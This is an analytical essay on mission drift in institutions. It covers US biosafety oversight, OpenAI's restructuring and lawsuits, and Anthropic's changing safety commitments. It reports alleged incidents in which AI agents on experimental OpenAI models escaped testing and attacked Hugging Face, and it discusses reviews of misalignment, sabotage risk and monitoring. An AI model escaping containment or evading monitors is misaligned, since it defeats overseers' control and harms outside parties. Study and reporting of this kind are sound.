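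Auditors have made less progress on whether the research is worth its risk. In 2023 GAO wrote that research of this type had led to influenza vaccines. In 2026 it found no broad agreement on how far such research had directly led to vaccines or treatments. The 2026 report is more careful, but it drew on only eleven publications, seven of them commentaries, and interviews with eight experts. GAO could check whether HHS had published its risk reviews, and found that it often had not, but estimating how many people would have died without the experiments is much harder.

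In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would extend its DNA guidelines to all biological hazards and strengthen the safety committees at research institutions. NIH also promises in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to remove "red tape" from low-risk work. These changes may be sensible, but NIH, the largest funder, would still write the safety rules for its own grantees.

### The 2026 policy and proposals for an independent reviewer

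The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that the policy could bring more research under review. However, it still let agencies such as NIH decide which experiments qualified, according to Reason (2025). In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, and the next month NIH suspended its funding for projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

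The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dates from 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such a result falls into a second category, which an agency may fund after a new "independent third-party review body" has examined the research.

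Scientists must first declare in writing whether their proposal falls into either category. For research in the second category, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and plan how to control them. The funding agency checks the declaration and sends the assessment to the review body. The review body should make a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency then makes the decision.

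The body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, officials may sit on it, and it can only advise. Members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not require them to come from outside the agencies whose grants they review. ASPR (2026), the HHS agency for emergency preparedness, promises in a summary of the policy that the body will evaluate research "rigorously and impartially". The policy allows this, but the body's structure does little to guarantee it.

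Under the 2017 framework, reviewers saw only what funders sent them. The new body may also audit up to 25% of the declarations in which scientists stated that their work was not dangerous, which is an important improvement. If it checked the full 25% at random, a single false declaration would have a 25% chance of being examined, and an institution that made four would have a 68% chance of having at least one examined. The body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations, so outsiders should eventually learn how often it objects, but they will learn less about how often agencies ignore it unless the agencies publish their decisions too.

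The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 2026, to establish the body. Research that NIH had already paused would stay suspended until the agencies finished their guidance and review arrangements (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objected that the banned categories were too broad and would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The objection is serious, although some ASM members have grants at stake. A regulator that stopped all risky research would avoid laboratory accidents but might leave the public less protected against natural disease.

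Some legislators want to take the decision away from the funders. The 2024 version of the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, whose nine members the president would appoint without regard to party. Legislators introduced bills for such a board in both chambers in March 2025, and federal agencies would need its approval to fund high-risk research. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) also proposes an independent authority. Congress would have to act to place oversight outside the department that funds the research, and to stop dangerous research at institutions that take no federal money. The 2026 policy only encourages those institutions to adopt similar precautions.

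Separation would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the board would still need experts, and most people who understand these experiments have worked in the field or depended on its grants. Atomic Energy Commission officials made a similar point about nuclear engineers in 1956.

### A separate regulator accused of promotion

Nigeria created a separate regulator for genetically modified crops, the National Biosafety Management Agency, by law in 2015. The next year the agency allowed the seed company Monsanto to sell a modified cotton and run field trials of modified maize. Environmental groups, notably the Health of Mother Earth Foundation, accused the agency of promoting the crops it was supposed to control. They pointed out that its board included the National Biotechnology Development Agency, a government body whose job is to advance the technology.

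The regulator replied that its task was to make sure that any modified crops in use were safe, not to promote or block them, and that it had assessed the risks before granting the permits. Its critics would probably have objected to almost any approval, so the approvals alone are weak evidence of capture. The promoter's seat on the board is better evidence, but the founding law created that seat, so it is a flaw in the agency's design rather than a later departure from its purpose. Statements from the two sides cannot settle the matter, but an auditor could learn more by checking how many applications the agency had refused or sent back, and whether the promoter's representative took part in board discussions of crops the promoter had helped to develop.

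## OpenAI: evidence from founding documents, filings and a trial

Few private organizations have left as full a record as OpenAI, although no auditor reports to the public on whether it keeps to its purpose. Because it began as a charity, it has had to file public tax returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its restructuring in 2025, and a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk brought private papers and sworn testimony into court in 2026.

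### Founding texts

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. Donors had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

The founding announcement on OpenAI's website no longer matches the original. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the day it came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's website a day later. In both, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence on the website now ends at "as possible". The edit removed the founders' only condition on distribution, though it may have been meant just to tidy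 a clumsy phrase.

OpenAI was more specific in 2016, when it told the tax authorities in its application for tax exemption that it did not plan to help develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It later did both. A lawyer who advises nonprofits told the reporters that a charity may change its plans if it reports the changes on its annual returns, as OpenAI had. The 2015 certificate of incorporation, which was the binding text, was also less restrictive than the application because it already covered distributing the technology as well as researching it.

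OpenAI published its Charter in early 2018 (Clark 2018). In the Charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, warned that it would need substantial resources, and predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocating safety would not be enough.

The Charter's boldest promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Keeping this promise could end OpenAI's whole business. But OpenAI would itself judge whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI, so outsiders would find it hard to prove a breach.

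The Charter, including this promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. By then OpenAI had also issued a newer set of principles. An article on index.vn compared the two and found the newer commitments vaguer, with more suggestions for the whole industry and fewer promises about OpenAI's own conduct.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it had created a company to raise the billions of dollars it would need for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board would control the company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment.

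Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost money. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the company, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI had about 100 employees at the time. It still planned to develop technology and "not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI to work out how to earn a return.

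Four months later, a partnership with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to license its technology. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that this did not contradict its philosophy, because the licenses would pay for its research and OpenAI could refuse any that conflicted with the mission.

The limit of 100 applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a separate limit with each later investor, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, and in 2021 Altman said the limit was in single digits. The post also cites press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the limits would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a limit would double in about four years and grow about sixfold in ten, so it would restrain only investors who took their money out fairly soon.

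### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. The board had the clear legal right to do this. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no seat on the board, and the other investors had agreed in writing that their interests would not take priority over the mission.

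Within days of Altman's dismissal, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back. The threat was credible because Microsoft could offer the staff both jobs and the computers they needed to continue their work. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with a company that had hardly any staff. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, lost their seats when he returned (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

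A group of nonprofits and labor leaders later told California's attorney general that employees had been protecting their financial stakes. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rejects this as an "outrageous claim" with no support. Some stakes were large. Brockman testified in 2026 that his was worth about $30 billion, but that is weak evidence of why hundreds of other people signed a letter in 2023.

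Whatever the employees' motives, the directors could not uphold Altman's dismissal without their support, as the theory of superstakeholders predicts. But the episode is a poorer test of whether profit overrode the mission, because the directors did not dismiss Altman over a particular dangerous product that he wanted to sell. The directors might also have kept more of the staff's support if they had explained their reasons to them beforehand.

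OpenAI afterward added five independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board, then gave up the position in July 2024. These reforms may have improved the board's judgment, but they did not make the board less dependent on OpenAI's staff or Microsoft's computers.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024, investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University. OpenAI confirmed to the state of California that its recent funding depended on "near-term structure changes" and that many other investors had declined to invest because of its existing structure.

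OpenAI's first recapitalization plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records. Critics argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that the charity's purpose was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, not to build it, so the directors would breach their duty if they gave up control over how it was built.

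In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. On 5 May 2025, after talks with the offices of the Delaware and California attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, its lawyers told California that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate that control. This was correct by then, but they were answering a petition from 9 April, before the plan changed. The change is good evidence that outside enforcement mattered, because OpenAI had spent months pursuing a structure without nonprofit control and credited civic leaders and the two attorneys general for the reversal in its announcement.

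### What the nonprofit exchanged

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation will receive more shares if their price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

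The limits on profit disappeared. This made the charity's income safer but cost it most of the gains from an extraordinary success. Suppose that the limited returns owed to investors and employees came to $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually earned $10 trillion for its owners, the old structure would have given the nonprofit $9 trillion, while a 26% stake gives it $2.6 trillion. If the company earned only $800 billion, everything could have gone to the investors and employees under the old structure, while a 26% stake brings in $208 billion. In this example, the foundation gains from the change if the total is below about $1.35 trillion and loses above that. (The example leaves out the extra shares and any stake the nonprofit held on the same limited terms as investors.)

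In 2019, the founders of the capped-profit company expected that, if they succeeded, it would create far more wealth than it owed to its investors and staff. Altman argued in May 2025 that the limits on profit had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors. If competition keeps profits modest, though, the limits would rarely apply and keeping them would cost investors little. Competition therefore makes the limits less of a concern but doesn't justify removing them, and the investors' conditions better explain the removal.

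Whether 26% was a fair share for the nonprofit depends largely on how likely the extraordinary case is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general hired her own financial adviser and did not object to the terms.

### The attorneys general's terms

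The attorneys general won stronger terms on control than on price. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the foundation's approval to change its mission or sell itself. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This is much stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the mission and profits.

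The foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a director. The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and the foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission.

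OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to choose directors, however small its financial stake becomes. Ebrahim confuses ownership with voting power in writing that the foundation, by keeping 26% of the shares, in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

Ebrahim's argument about the people involved is better supported. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The terms required only one of the seven to leave the company's board within a year. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide that training.

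The foundation's directors may also give up the special shares, which would end its control. The agreement entitles California to advance notice of some of the most important changes but gives it no veto, so it would have to go to court to stop them. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its will in 2023, but on balance the result supports his point.

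### The word "safely"

OpenAI greatly shortened the description of its mission in its tax return for 2024, which became public in November 2025. Ebrahim noticed that the description no longer included the word "safely". Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier return had included it, but Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted the wording from each year's return and found a more complicated history.

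| Tax year | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Help the world "build safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2021 | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Included |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Included |
| 2024 | None | Omitted |

"Safely" therefore appeared in only two returns, though every return before 2024 mentioned safety in some form. The 2024 mission statement, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", is almost identical to the wording in the 2018 Charter. OpenAI may simply have replaced an old description with its usual one, and it still discusses safety elsewhere on its website.

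The other deletion is more revealing because OpenAI kept describing itself as free from any need to generate a financial return for years after it began taking investors' money. Removing the phrase made its tax return more accurate. Willison also found that OpenAI dropped a promise to share its plans openly when it filed its 2018 return. That same year, OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected to publish less.

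Ebrahim fears that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. The attorneys general's terms partly address this concern because they mention safety explicitly. But under those terms, directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone, and "benefits all of humanity" gives little guidance on how much risk is acceptable. A director could sincerely conclude that releasing a risky but useful model benefits humanity more than delaying it.

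How OpenAI treats its safety staff would be better evidence than its wording. Ebrahim cites a report in the newsletter Platformer that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team. A company can close a team and reassign its work, so the closure is weak evidence without figures for the share of staff and computing power that OpenAI devotes to safety.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity into a commercial business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion redirected to charity, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure.

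After a three-week trial, the jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The court did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

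Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust. OpenAI argued that he sued too late, because his direct donations ended in 2017 and everyone knew about the for-profit company in 2019. Musk answered that the breach became complete, or at least clear to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, he said, OpenAI removed the limits on profit. The judge had twice refused to end the case before trial, because whether he had sued in time depended on disputed facts.

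OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict was "substantive" and confirmed that Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor. But the jury's finding that Musk sued too late does not show that his complaint was false. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the question was factual and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

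The testimony is more useful than the verdict for judging drift. Molo obtained a journal Brockman kept in OpenAI's early days, in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out of it. But Musk's own account was awkward for his case. He testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman said that he had demanded control, stopped his donations when they refused, and tried to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

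These accounts conflict about who behaved badly, but they agree that the founders were discussing a for-profit company within a few years of starting a charity. The founders' quarrel was at least partly over who would own and control the company. This suggests that several of them saw the nonprofit form as a means they could give up. The testimony is much less informative about whether they have kept to the purpose of benefiting humanity.

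During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen his 2025 agreement in light of the new evidence, as Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its safety practices, not its restructuring. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for more than two days when they should have been confined to a test environment. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, broke its own policies and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. It reports at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during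 testing.

The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. It could win on both counts without proving drift, since an organization can be careless while sincerely pursuing its purpose. But Bonta also blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Internal messages showing that managers knew of a danger and went ahead to save time would be strong evidence that OpenAI chose speed over safety when the two conflicted. No court has yet tested these allegations.

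The attack also exposes a weakness in the 2025 terms. The safety committee has an explicit power to stop releases, but these models did their damage before anyone released them. The committee could also review safety during development, so the terms nominally covered the danger. Under the same terms, the attorney general was supposed to get quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about the company's operations. But he had to serve a subpoena in September, and in November he complained that OpenAI had still not answered his detailed questions. The US Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 reforms had a similar gap, because they opened up the licensing of reactors but not the research behind it.

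### Did OpenAI need the money?

OpenAI defends its changes by arguing that no charity could have raised enough money for frontier research, and that the foundation still controls the business.

The first claim is right about the sums. OpenAI told California that GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as a model it had released two years earlier. As part of the 2025 restructuring, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). That contract is worth more than the assets of any American charity. The largest is now the OpenAI Foundation, which had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports from the foundation's tax return.

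OpenAI's need for investors does not show that it had to offer them unlimited profits, though. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, while the limits on profits were in place. Within two months of OpenAI removing them, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. This fits OpenAI's claim that the limits were holding it back, but investors were also putting large sums into other AI companies at the time. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether investors had turned down higher limits before OpenAI offered to remove them.

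OpenAI's reason for raising money has also changed. In 2019 it wanted the money to build AGI and hoped to postpone the question of products. In 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services available to everyone. Giving people useful tools may well benefit humanity, but a large part of the need for capital now comes from OpenAI's decision to become a mass-market business, so OpenAI cannot treat that need simply as something its research requires.

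That need will probably lead to more outside owners. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) thought the company had few other places to find the enormous sums it required.

### Does the foundation have control?

The foundation has real legal powers, and its powers over safety are more explicit than the nonprofit's were in 2019, but its finances give it a reason not to use them. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. If its safety committee blocked an important model and the shares fell by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave away in grants that year.

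Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presents this link as an advantage. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) points out that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation can spend on its charitable work, starting with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The grants have grown quickly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026. But every new program gives the directors another good cause that would suffer if they slowed the company down.

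The nonprofit also had some interest in profits under the old structure, but it would have received most of its money only after investors had reached the limits on their returns. Now the value of its endowment rises and falls with the company's product decisions. The nonprofit's directors could reduce this conflict of interest by selling shares and diversifying, because their right to appoint the company's directors comes from the special shares, not the size of the nonprofit's stake.

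They would still need the cooperation of the people who build the models. OpenAI has become somewhat less dependent on Microsoft, which in 2025 gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing. OpenAI's employees are as hard to replace as they were in 2023, and they now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

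## Anthropic: evidence from its safety policies and its stock-market filing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a rival in 2021, arguing that careful people should be among those building the most powerful AI. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), an essay on its website, the company said that many dangers appear only in the most capable models, so a laboratory had to build such models to study them. It also said that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. It released Claude only after publicly available models had narrowed the gap.

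Some people understood Anthropic to have promised never to push the frontier forward, but the essay contains no such promise. On the forum page *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalls accusing the company of breaking such a promise. According to the critic, many employees disputed this and said that the company's safety policy, unlike any vague early promises, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold it to. Anthropic has published each version of that policy with a log of changes, so outsiders can check whether and how the commitment has changed.

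### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) issued the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangers in its AI models trigger which precautions. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Claude was then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

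Anthropic promised to pause training, or delay a release, whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, grew fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If danger began at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that narrowly passed at 99 units would face its next test at 396, still below the danger point.

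After a warning, Anthropic would stop training. If the company decided the test had been too cautious, it had to write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until the new safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In the policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, a position meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals, describes the policy as unilateral and calls the promise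 to pause perhaps its "most notable aspect".

### Changes before 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but made the testing rules more flexible. The company had reviewed its first year and found several small failures, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set had not been designed to provide the required sixfold margin. The new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had produced hurried tests and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but in each case the company relaxed a requirement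 it had missed.

Anthropic dropped two more requirements shortly before they would have mattered. The 2023 policy required the company to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. Anthropic removed this rule in March 2025 and put level 3 safeguards into effect that May. Also in May, it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the model. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people tricking the public version into helping them, and that few employees could steal the model.

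By then Anthropic had also changed its position on rivals. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The footnote did not limit this to an extreme emergency. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

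### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, as reported. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
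| When Anthropic must pause training | A model nears the next level and its safeguards are not ready | A model in training matches one that needs stronger security, and the security is not ready | Only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If a rival is careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Preparing for a pause | Plan finances to afford one | Write procedures and run exercises | No specific duty |

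The two remaining commitments to delay concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

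Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careful rival and one careless one. Anthropic would lose the most from pausing in this situation, which is also the one it thought likely enough to prepare for. A company with a six-month lead would have to delay for at most about six months, because the duty to delay ends when the lead does.

In May 2025 Anthropic required a model that could dramatically speed up AI development to have, at a minimum, security that would stop governments from stealing it. In 2026 it replaced this requirement with a recommendation that the industry adopt similar security. For itself, it promised to run ambitious security research, monitor its own AI development closely and publish the results.

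The rewrite also tightened some rules. Under both the 2025 and 2026 versions, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough. Since 2026, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if a major reason for going ahead is that rivals pose similar risks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outsiders must review the report if it covers the most capable models and leaves out important information.

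Anthropic revised the policy again in April, clarifying that it may still pause whenever it thinks best and giving the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. All regular-clearance staff previously had to receive the complete risk reports. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reduced this requirement to at least 200 employees, with the others receiving a lightly edited version. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice that a public report has omitted something important.

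The July version also changed what counts as automated AI research. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI tools, and the tools double it, the overall pace is unchanged and the threshold has not been crossed, even though AI has doubled the speed of research. Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue without accelerating. Both of the remaining commitments to delay depend on this definition, as does the mandatory outside review.

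### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that security able to withstand the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

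The company considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued for staying at the frontier because it feared that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

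Anthropic can point to results from the earlier policy. It built better filters against requests for help with weapons because the policy required them, and it used them even when it was unsure that a model had crossed the policy's threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began to require them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, confirms that the company dropped its commitment to pause but finds that it did not lower any existing safeguard.

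Critics reply that Anthropic asked people to rely on the old promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The critic on the forum page recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses. The passage the critic was answering accepts that people easily got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

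The critics are right about the promise. Ambiguous tests and a less helpful government were partly new, but competition was not, and Anthropic had ruled out careless rivals as an excuse in 2023. It withdrew the commitment openly, following its own procedure for changing the policy, rather than secretly breaking it. It did so before reaching the levels at which it expected the old policy to become very hard to meet, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

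It is harder to judge whether the company has also drifted from its broader purpose. If pausing alone would make the world less safe, then dropping the promise served "responsible development", and the mistake was making the promise unconditional. But the company benefited from the trust that the unconditional promise earned, and the conditional one that replaced it is much easier to keep.

### Unwelcome findings and a costly refusal

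Anthropic has published much that a company interested only in sales might have withheld. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of a junior researcher. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a detailed case that the model was not pursuing harmful goals. But Anthropic admitted that judging this ability was becoming difficult and "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it did not read its policy as requiring one.

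METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and, under an earlier name, advised Anthropic on its 2023 policy, examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals. In its *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

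The review is good evidence that Anthropic lets informed critics speak freely. It is much weaker evidence that the company is safe, because the low risk depends on the models being limited and will rise as they improve. METR's finding about the withheld examples also shows why it matters who sees the complete reports.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is better evidence that the company will give up business. It began in early 2026 over Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports. Such sanctions can also drive away other customers, because firms that sell to the military may have to avoid the sanctioned company's products. The dispute was still unresolved in June, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to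 watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status might lead some investors to value its shares less. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one of the government's measures, the supply-chain designation, was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

A company that cared only about revenue would probably have conceded sooner, though a reputation for principle can also attract customers and staff. The dispute was about who could use Claude and for what, so it does not show whether Anthropic would delay a more powerful model while a rival caught up, the sacrifice the 2023 policy required.

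### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted somebody other than investors to choose most of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, describes a trust whose expert members would gain this power over time through a special class of shares. Under the original terms, these shares would elect three of five directors after the company had raised $6 billion, or by May 2027 at the latest. Investors would elect one of the other two, and founders and employees the other. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that the trust was due to gain its majority by 2025.

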